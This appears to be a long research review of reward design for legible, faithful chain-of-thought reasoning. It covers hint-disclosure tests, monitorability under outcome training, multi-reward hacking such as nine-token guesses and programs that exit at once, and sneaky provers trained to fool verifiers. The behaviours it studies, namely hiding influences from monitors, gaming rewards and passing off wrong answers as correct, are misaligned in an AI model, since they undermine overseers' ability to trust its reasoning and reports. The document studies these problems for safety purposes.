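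Kim and Lee also prove a result about an idealised form of the game, in which the verifier moves first and both sides play perfectly. At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution. This shows that the game's equilibrium is the desired outcome, but not that training a small verifier on a limited set of examples will reach it.

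In the experiment, the solver and the translator were 7-billion-parameter models, the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were school-level mathematics.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single model is less informative. Kim and Lee built that baseline with different models and several changes to Kirchner and colleagues' method, and stopped its training at the fourth round. Their single model also had to write its proof without first solving the problem, whereas the translator started from a complete solution. They acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap.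 Letting the single model reason privately before writing its proof would show how much of the benefit comes from separating the rewards.

There is little evidence yet that the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows why that may not help. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver writes out 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which text is right.

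A more basic objection is that a translation need not show how the solver reached its answer. "Faithful" in this game means only that the final answers match. The translator is instructed to follow the solver's reasoning, but no part of the reward measures whether it does. If the solver had copied its answer from a hint, the translator could write a clean derivation that never mentions the hint, and would get a higher reward if the verifier found that derivation more convincing. The method can therefore raise legibility without improving faithfulness, and can even hide a lack of it. This matters less when the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, because a valid proof is enough for that. But the solver's original text is better evidence of whether the solver cheats.

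### Rewarding outcomes only

The third approach gives no reward for transparency. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can teach a model merely to make it look good, so the designer rewards only the outcome and measures the reasoning only to monitor it. The case for this policy depends on whether training on outcomes leaves the reasoning informative. Several of the experiments described earlier found that it does not, but others are more encouraging.

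Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared ordinary models with models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They used the hint test, which checks whether a model candidly reports the effect of a cue on its answer. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. To count as candid, the reasoning had to say that the cue had changed the model's choice, not merely repeat the cue.

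| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black squares marking answers | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted into the model's own earlier turn | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user asking "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

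DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same base as R1, described the professor's influence only 7% of the time. Chua and Evans suspect that the rewards partly explain the difference. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model that reads the whole response, and it may score a tidy argument higher than an admission that the model deferred to a professor. To test this, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which disclosed the cue. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response that did not disclose the cue higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. A reward based only on the answer would have been the same for both responses.

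This supports the policy only indirectly. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of reward models they could not obtain, and they compared finished models that differed in more than their rewards. DeepSeek also rewarded R1's reasoning for consistent language, so R1 was not trained on outcomes alone. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning disclosed the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. A model can therefore learn to disclose such influence by imitation rather than from outcome rewards.

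The absolute rates at which models acknowledge hints are also low or uncertain. In a similar test by Anthropic, R1 mentioned the hints it had used 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. When the hint was information that the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation or unethically, R1 mentioned it only 19% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) later measured 74.8% for R1, but with more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. Even at that rate, R1 didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint had influenced. The results for R1 differ so much between the two tests that no single figure is very reliable.

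A better test of the policy follows the same model through outcome training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) did this with two small models, of 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long chains of thought. They rewarded only correct answers and format. Monitorability means how well another model can tell from the reasoning whether something such as a hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears.

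| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability improved early in training and then mostly stalled. The early gains may be somewhat overstated, because each is based on the highest score reached in the first 300 steps, and random variation can only raise a maximum. The averages also hide losses, such as the marked drops in monitorability on code and on a test for sandbagging when the 4-billion-parameter model trained on science.

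The choice of training tasks affected monitorability more than how capable the models became. Training on instructions with strict requirements helped most, even when it came last. The larger model's best score was 0.54 without such data and 0.64 when Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of it. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, perhaps because it found too few correct solutions to develop consistent habits. Better performance sometimes came with lower monitorability. For example, raising the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29. Developers can therefore influence transparency through their choice of training tasks, without rewarding it.

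These gains may not reflect a closer link between reasoning and answer. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the models paid more attention to the prompt, and tended to be lower when they paid more attention to their own reasoning while writing the answer. The tests put hints in the prompt, so a model could score well by discussing the prompt thoroughly, even if its reasoning did not determine its answer. Xiong and colleagues call this risk a "false sense of monitorability". To check for it, they altered the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed accordingly. The results of this check agreed closely with the monitorability scores on most tasks for the larger model, but the agreement varied for the smaller one.

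Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even when the reward does not score that reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a faulty task reward as one cause of lost monitorability. If a test accepts wrong answers, the model can learn to exploit it, and the outcome reward does nothing to keep the reasoning informative about the exploit. The paper also lists pressures that other researchers have raised. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output, so habits learned for one can spread to the other.

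Developers can also break the policy by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had seen models' chains of thought during training, but its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that this evidence rules out a large and obvious effect but not a subtler one that still does serious damage. The same difficulty applies to the policy as a whole, because a developer who only observes transparency needs measures sensitive enough to detect when it starts to decline.

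Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue for adding a separate training stage instead of relying on observation. This stage trains the model to increase the mutual information between its chain of thought and its output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning was still intact. The method applies the task reward and the transparency objective at different times, but it trains the reasoning directly, which the outcomes-only policy is meant to avoid. A private code could also have high mutual information with the output, so developers would still need to check separately that people can understand what the model writes.

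## Does the easier reward crowd out the harder one?

Defenders of sums can argue that a well-chosen weight is enough, since any weight between 0.125 and 5 selects the clear solver in the running example. Defenders of gates reply that a model usually finds one reward much easier to earn than the other, and will earn the easy one and neglect the hard one at almost any weight. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who proposed the normalised gate. They offer a theory of how crowding out happens and experiments on five language models. Their primary reward is always for correctness, and their auxiliary reward is for something easier, such as brevity.

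### A model with three actions

Li and colleagues model training on one prompt as a choice among three actions. The null action earns nothing. The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward and is correct with probability η. The hard action earns both rewards with probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it is still correct with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing.

| Action | Both rewards | Correctness only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
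|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Hard | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

They call η the compatibility of the two rewards and ρ the primary success rate, which is low on difficult problems. Let f(c, a) be the combined score of a response, where c and a are 1 or 0 for correctness and the auxiliary reward. The average scores are

easy: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(0,1)

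hard: η f(1,1) + (1 − η)[ρ f(1,0) + (1 − ρ) f(0,0)]

The first term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one subtracts the second line from the first. A rule is symmetric if it gives the two rewards equal standing, so that f(0,1) equals f(1,0). Replacing one with the other leaves a gap in favour of the easy action of

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the rule is a sum with equal weights. The easy action earns an average reward of 1.10 and the hard action 1.01, so the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The easy action is correct 10% of the time and the hard action 91%. Choosing the easy action therefore lowers accuracy by 81 percentage points to gain 0.09 of reward. It has the higher reward because it always earns its point, while the hard action sometimes fails to.

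The first theorem describes how this gap affects training with GRPO. It assumes that η and ρ are both below 1, and that rewards are combined by a symmetric rule that gives a higher score to one reward than to none and never lowers the score when a response earns an additional reward. It also replaces the random updates of real training with their averages. Under these assumptions, the probability of the easy action tends to 1 from any starting point, even if the hard action is much more likely at first.

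The theorem establishes where training ends, but not how long it takes to get there. In one simulation, with η and ρ as above, the model started with probabilities of 0.45 for the hard action and 0.05 for the easy one. The hard action's probability rose at first, and the easy action's took 10,235 updates to reach 99%. With other values, it took about a million. The proof also doesn't cover standardising each reward separately, which *GDPO* recommends. In simulations of that method, the model ended with the easy action when η was 0.1 but kept the hard action when η was 0.2.

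Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values the auxiliary behaviour as much as v correct answers, the hard action is better only when ρ exceeds v. On a problem with ρ = 0.2, a designer who would trade one correct answer for four transparent ones (v of at least 0.25) should prefer the easy action. Li and colleagues use the term "multi-reward hacking" only when the combined score ranks actions differently from the designer's true preference.

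The two-action model also leaves out the clear solver, the option that matters most in the running example, because neither action earns both rewards more often than the other. If a policy with the clear solver's rates were available, it would average 1.6 under the equal sum, compared with 1.10 for the easy action. The theorem therefore does not show that a sum favors clear guesses when the trained model could learn to be both clear and correct, and that question needs experiments.

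The second theorem replaces the symmetric rule with the normalised gate, with correctness as the condition. The easy action now averages only η, and the hard action averages η + (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). With the same numbers and λ = 1, these averages are 0.10 and 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that the averaged updates lead to the hard action from any starting point and for any positive λ, if η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. In the simulation above, this took 395 updates.

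### Why a small weight can fail

A sum can weight the rewards unequally. If the auxiliary reward has weight w, the gap becomes (1 − η)(w − ρ), and the hard action has the higher average reward whenever w is below ρ. This supports the defenders of sums when there is only one problem, but a training set mixes problems of different difficulty. On a problem where ρ is 0.05, the weight would have to be below 0.05.

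Under GRPO, even that may not be small enough. When no response in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as in the earlier example, where a weight of 0.01 acted like a weight of 1. If one of eight wrong responses is short, it receives an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, at any positive weight. The seven longer responses become less likely, although one of them may have been close to a solution.

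Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for several success rates, assuming that no response can earn both rewards. For GRPO, this weight can depend on which action the model is most likely to take at the start of training.

| Success rate ρ | Largest safe weight without the division | GRPO, model starts mostly on the hard action | GRPO, model starts mostly on the easy action |
|---|---|---|---|
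| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any below 1 | Any below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

With a sum, the division widens the range of safe weights on problems the model usually solves and narrows it on hard ones. When ρ was 0.2 or lower, none of the weights tested down to 0.001 was safe, even for a model that initially chose the hard action 85% of the time.

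### Brevity, negative answers and fast programs

The main experiments trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard problems from Big-Math, a collection of math problems with checkable answers. One auxiliary reward went to every response under 200 tokens. Short correct solutions exist, so a model could earn both this reward and the one for correctness. Another auxiliary reward imitated a faulty grader and went to every negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a model could rarely earn it with a correct answer.

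The table gives pass@4, the share of unseen problems on which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training signal | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
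| Equal sum, standardised separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Equal sum, no division | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Constraint (Lagrangian) | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Minimum of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Correctness gate, λ = 1 | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, nearly every rule except the gate produced a model that wrote about nine tokens, just enough for a guess. Asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the equal sum answered 1, with no working. The gated model worked through the powers and gave the correct answer, 4.

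With equal weights, training on the sum produced a collapsed policy that scored higher on that sum than the gated model did. On single attempts, the collapsed 4-billion-parameter model was correct 20.7% of the time and short every time, for an average total of about 1.21. The gated model was correct 43.8% of the time and short 70.5% of the time, for a total of 1.14. Individual updates can also discourage correct answers. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct response can get a negative advantage when its total includes other rewards. If one response is correct and short, another is correct and long, and two are wrong and short, the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 1. Training then discourages the long correct response as much as each of the two short wrong ones.

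The 0.9 to 0.1 weighting failed for a different reason. The collapsed 4-billion-parameter model scores 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1.000 = 0.28 on this sum, while the model trained on correctness alone would score 0.9 × 0.503 + 0.1 × 0.199, or about 0.47. The sum was higher for the better model, but training still ended at the worse one. This is consistent with the account of hard prompts, because the model answered 4.8% of problems correctly before training. If all the problems were equally difficult, 67% of groups of eight responses would contain no correct one, and the share would be higher if difficulty varied.

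In one setting, the same weighting did not crowd out correctness. When the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, the larger model scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 from rewarding correctness alone, and gave negative answers only 4.1% of the time. The smaller model almost always gave negative answers at every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and a lower weight only delayed this. The larger model may have learned to solve problems before it gave negative answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them, but the experiment does not establish this.

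The calculated thresholds suggest that a sum with a small weight and no division by the standard deviation is still a good candidate. Li and colleagues did not try this combination, as their runs without the division all used equal weights.

The constrained run shows how hard the damage can be to undo. The constraint required at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. Once the model exceeded that level, the constraint's multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving the model to train on correctness alone. When the auxiliary reward was for brevity, the model still finished with nine-token guesses, probably because it had stopped producing the longer attempts it needed to learn from. This is weak evidence against constraints in general, because the run set a minimum for the easy reward but not for correctness. Faithful GRPO, which constrains the quality of reasoning,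 did not collapse in this way.

Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives credit only for joint success, but it produced less joint success than the gate. In the brevity experiment, 20.5% of the larger model's responses were both correct and short under the minimum, compared with 33.2% under the gate. A long correct solution gets no reward under the minimum, so the rule does not encourage learning to solve a problem first and shorten the solution later. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not help either. The equal sum still collapsed with a weak penalty, and the model learned little with a strong one.

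The gate shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one, and lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 points. Wrong answers became short too. On the smaller model, the share of responses that were short and wrong was about 7% after training on correctness alone and 39% with the gate. Short wrong answers received no reward, but the model cannot predict which of its answers will be correct, so a habit that is rewarded on some problems spreads to the rest. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

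For programming, Li and colleagues rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, a limit that some correct programs can meet. The larger model's pass@4 was 0.593 when trained for correctness alone, 0.350 with the equal sum and 0.595 with the gate. About 20% of the programs it wrote after training with the sum were both correct and faster than a human reference solution, nearly as many as the gate's 21.5%. In a separate test, the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The model trained with the sum learned to write programs that exit at once, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 for the gate.

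Results on other models suggest that crowding out depends on how hard the primary task is. Two Llama models initially answered correctly about half of the problems chosen to suit them. With an equal sum of correctness and brevity rewards, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was somewhere between 55% and 62%, because it learned to reason within the length limit. Its accuracy reached 62.7% with the gate and 76.6% with the correctness reward alone. But the reward for negative answers destroyed accuracy on both Llama models under every rule except the gate.

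A run can also fail late in training. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the equal sum with negative answers matched the accuracy of the correctness reward alone for most of training, then fell to 4.4%. A developer who stopped training earlier would have concluded that the sum worked.

### Choosing the anchor by drift

A gate needs one reward as its condition. Li and colleagues call this reward the anchor and propose a way to choose it without knowing which reward matters more. They briefly train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone and measure how far each copy moves from the original. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor, and joint training starts again from the original model. They call the whole procedure Trust-Anchored Gating.

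The measure is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. It is the average logarithm of how much more probable the newly trained model's responses have become, divided by their average length. In the three-action model, if training leads to always taking an action that originally had probability q, the drift before dividing by length is −log q. This is 0.7 for an action originally taken half the time and 6.9 for one taken one time in a thousand, so adopting a trick that the original model almost never used produces a large drift.

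The method picked correctness in every setting. Per token, the auxiliary reward moved the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. This result depends on which model is sampled. When Li and colleagues sampled from the original model instead, brevity appeared to move the larger model less than correctness did, because the original model almost never writes the bare guesses that reveal the trick.

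The result for brevity also seems to depend on measuring drift per token. On the smaller model, drift per token was 3.47 when training for brevity and 0.29 when training for correctness. If the model trained for brevity writes 9 tokens and the one trained for correctness writes 300, total drift is about 31 for brevity and 87 for correctness, which reverses the ranking.

The method could also pick the wrong anchor for a transparency reward. Many models already write fairly clearly, so training for clarity might move a model less than training it to solve problems it usually gets wrong, and clarity would then become the condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with what the designer wants. A designer who already knows which goal comes first can choose it directly.

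### Weights against a gate when the model is already capable

*GDPO* compares the same two remedies under easier conditions, in the experiment with a 4,000-token limit described earlier. The model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, already solved an average of 68% of problems across five mathematics test sets, and the limit leaves enough room for real working. The table adds results on AIME, one of those sets, for lower weights with each reward standardised separately.

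| Weight on length | Accuracy, sum | Over the limit, sum | Accuracy, gate | Over the limit, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. Under the sum, the model stayed within the limit almost as often when the length reward's weight was cut from 1 to 0.5, and clearly less often only when it was cut to 0.25. The easier reward took priority, as defenders of gates would expect. Training curves for a smaller model show the length reward nearing its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped.

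With separate standardisation, the smaller model's correctness then recovered and kept improving, but under ordinary GRPO it partially collapsed, starting to fall again after about 400 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the sum with separate standardisation, averaged between 68.6% and 69.3% accuracy across all five test sets, slightly above its starting level. The gate added between 1.6 and 2.2 points at each weight. Some of this gain may come from weaker pressure on length, since the gated models exceeded the length limit more often at every weight. With ordinary GRPO and equal weights, the gate raised the average share of overlong responses from 0.9% to 10.7% and left average accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. A fairer comparison would lower the length reward's weight in the sum until both models exceeded the limit equally often.

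Together with the Llama results, this shows that summing the rewards is most dangerous when the model rarely succeeds at the harder goal and can earn the easier reward with a trivial response. When the model already does well and the second reward is compatible with good answers, a poorly chosen weight seems to lower accuracy by a few points.

### Crowding out behind a gate

A gate does not fully prevent the easier reward from interfering with the harder one, because standardisation still cancels the size of the bonus when every response in a group is correct.

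Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, calculate how large this effect can be when each reward is standardised separately. If all eight responses in a group are correct and one scores 0.01 lower than the rest on length, that response's advantage is −2.47 before the final rescaling across the batch. In a group where four responses are correct and short enough and four are wrong, each wrong response gets −1.87, so a trivial difference in length can count for more than a wrong answer.

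In one experiment, three models were trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with gated rewards for length in every task. Removing the gated rewards raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on every model, while halving their weight helped far less. But removing them also lowered writing scores by more than four points, so it was not a general solution.

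Their remedy adjusts the second reward so that it cannot contradict the first. The default version gives equal scores to all responses with the highest possible score on the first reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised the mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8. On a task with right and wrong answers, however, it also means that all correct answers score the same. If the second reward were for transparency, a clear correct solution would earn no more than an opaque one.

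The magnified reward need not do harm if it favours reasoning that also helps with the task. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems, treating the most common answer in each group of responses as correct. Responses that gave this answer could gain or lose at most 0.05, depending on a pattern in the model's uncertainty as it wrote. They show that the weight on this adjustment nearly cancels when all the responses agree, so even a small term can control the whole update. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests was still 2.08 points higher than with training that left out the term.

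### How far this carries over to transparency

None of the auxiliary rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments measured transparency. These rewards were easy to earn by design, and a bare guess or an empty program could satisfy them. The results apply most directly to transparency rewards that a model can also earn without solving the task. A judge that scores only readability may give high marks to a short, confident, wrong answer. A test of whether the reasoning supports the answer can pass a coherent argument for a false conclusion. DeepSeek's language reward gives full marks to any answer written entirely in the right language, however little work it contains.

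Yet DeepSeek reported only a slight loss in coding and almost none in mathematics. Its reward for keeping to one language was easy to earn, but a model can usually write a long, correct solution just as well in one language as in two. In Li and colleagues' terms, the compatibility η was probably high, and the gap between the easy and hard actions shrinks as η approaches 1. A brevity reward is more dangerous because it can lead the model to drop the working it needs to reach the answer. A requirement for legible reasoning may fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how much the model relies on steps that are hard to explain.

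The closest real example is Verma's search agent. When its rewards were summed, its exact-answer accuracy fell while its grounding reward rose. A wrong answer can easily contain words from a retrieved passage, so the grounding reward had the weakness the theory requires. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. The evidence is mixed, since a later comparison run without the gate got worse but did not collapse. A run that rewarded only the answer did collapse, with the agent making needless search calls, so removing the auxiliary rewards did more harm there than summing them.

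Transparency is often the harder goal. On the hint tests described earlier, models failed to disclose many of the influences on their answers and almost never disclosed some kinds. Li and colleagues' experiments do not show how to protect transparency when it is the harder goal, and their arithmetic gives reason to doubt that a correctness gate would protect it.

Suppose the roles are reversed. An opaque action is always correct and is transparent 10% of the time. A candid action is transparent 91% of the time and correct 10% of the time, and it is always transparent when it is correct. The equal sum again gives 1.10 to the easy action, which is now the opaque one, and 1.01 to the hard one. A correctness gate with λ = 1 gives the opaque action 0.55 and the candid action 0.10, so the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.45. Gating on transparency instead reverses the order, with 0.10 for the opaque action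 and 0.505 for the candid one, but the candid action is wrong 90% of the time.

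## Should clear reasoning earn credit when the answer is wrong?

In that example, most of the candid action's transparent answers are wrong. A sum still rewards those wrong answers for transparency, while a correctness gate does not. For the clear solver, the choice between a sum and a gate affects the 27% of responses that are transparent but wrong.

The main argument against credit is that a model can collect it without doing the task. The clear guesser gets 80% of its transparency reward from wrong answers, and in Li and colleagues' experiments a similar incentive produced nine-token guesses. A wrong solution that a judge rates highly may well mislead a reader too, so rewarding it could teach the model to make its mistakes harder to notice. Faithful GRPO counts consistency only on correct answers for this reason.

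The argument for credit is that readers most need clear reasoning when the answer is wrong, because the reasoning is often the only place where they could find the mistake. Unreadable reasoning may do little harm when the answer is right. A gate that gives the transparency reward only for correct answers doesn't reward the model for making its mistakes easy to find.

A gate can even discourage candour. Suppose one of four responses is correct, and one of the three wrong ones ends with an admission that its answer fails. Under the gate, every wrong response gets an advantage of about −0.58. GRPO applies that advantage to every token, so training makes the admission less likely along with the mistake. If the admission earns 0.2 under a sum, the candid response gets −0.24 and the other two wrong responses get −0.73, so training discourages the candid response less. But if the admission earns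 more than a third of a point, the candid response gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces its wrong solution too.

### Candour that earns nothing

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured what happens to admissions of failure when training does not reward them. In their main task, Countdown, the model must write an expression that uses each of four given numbers once and equals a target. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that already reported many of its failures, trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only success, and repeated the training 20 times.

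The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. On average they admitted 63%, close to the starting model's 68%, with ten runs above the starting rate and ten below. Candour therefore persisted but varied unpredictably between runs, and a run's solve rate gave little indication of whether it had become less candid. Some models stopped after a failure without admitting it. Others presented the wrong answer as correct, which happened in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

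Much the same happened with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should write it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to include the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Feng and colleagues conclude that a behaviour drifts when training does not specify when it should occur.

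They also found the pressure against admitting failure described above. In groups that contained both successes and failures, the shared advantage counted against failure reports in all 517 relevant cases. Shielding the report's words from that advantage raised admissions by an average of 19 percentage points across only three pairs of runs. Later experiments did not show that shielding made the runs more alike.

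### The prover-verifier game

Rewarding clear reasoning regardless of the answer would be safer with a judge that is hard to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained such a judge alongside the model and ran what seems to be the first direct comparison of these rules on language models.

The larger model, called the prover, writes solutions to school-level mathematics problems, and the smaller verifier scores them. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the prover. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

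Training proceeds in rounds. Each round trains a new verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and all earlier provers, and then trains a new prover against that verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky solutions change. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover works out Shawna's age correctly but then writes that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reaches 75, an error that is harder to spot because all the arithmetic is correct.

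Kirchner and colleagues place two conditions on the prover's reward. A solution is role-aligned if it is correct when the prover plays the helpful role, or wrong when the prover plays the sneaky role.

1. Any role-aligned solution earns more than any solution that is not role-aligned.
2. Among role-aligned solutions, a higher verifier score earns more.

They prove that these conditions are enough in an idealised game where the verifier moves first and the provers can write anything. The verifier can always avoid errors by accepting exactly the correct solutions, so at equilibrium it makes no mistakes on what the provers write. If it would still accept a wrong solution that neither prover writes, the second condition means that the sneaky prover would earn more by writing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The first condition means that a helpful prover that gave a wrong answer would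 earn more by switching to a correct one. At equilibrium, the helpful prover is therefore always correct and no wrong solution convinces the verifier. The proof does not establish whether training will reach this equilibrium.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The first puts convincingness ahead of correctness. It subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score and gives −1 to any solution that is not above average, whether or not it is correct. An above-average solution receives the resulting score if it is role-aligned and the negative of that score if it is not. The second reward is a correctness gate, which gives role-aligned solutions the verifier's score and all others −2. The third uses the verifier's score alone and has no roles.

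The table applies the three rewards to four invented solutions in the helpful role, with an average verifier score of zero.

| Solution | Verifier score | Convincingness first | Correctness gate | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

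Only the gate meets both conditions. Putting convincingness first gives the fairly convincing wrong solution a higher reward than the unconvincing correct one, which breaks the first condition. This reward is still stricter than a sum, because in the helpful role it never gives a wrong solution a positive amount, and it penalizes a very convincing wrong solution the most.

The theory therefore favours the gate, but training with the gate went worse. With convincingness first, the sneaky prover needed more training steps with each round to find wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, which suggests that the verifier was becoming harder to fool. With the gate, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

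Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gate makes the two roles write in different styles. Under the gate, a sneaky prover can raise its reward immediately by being wrong in any way, and its accuracy did fall quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly. If sneaky solutions look different from helpful ones, the verifier can predict correctness from style and learns little about mathematics. To check this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had produced a solution. When the reward put convincingness first, the model was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. Under the gate, the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

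The comparison somewhat favored the first reward, because Kirchner and colleagues had tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for that reward, then reused it for the gate. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped. Because the gated model trained poorly, they didn't ask people to judge its solutions, so nobody knows whether those solutions were less legible.

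The third reward gives credit for convincing solutions whether or not they are correct. In each round, the prover eventually learned to score well with the verifier while giving mostly wrong answers, and the researchers stopped training when its accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifier became more robust. A small pilot study found no significant change in how well people could judge the solutions, but its participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

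### What people could check in 45 seconds

The main human test used the reward that puts convincingness first. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. They told the contractors to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

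OpenAI reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained heavily on correctness alone as when checking those from a less heavily trained model. The heavily trained model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Legibility fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers were most likely to need it. This supports the case for giving clear reasoning credit even when the answer is wrong.

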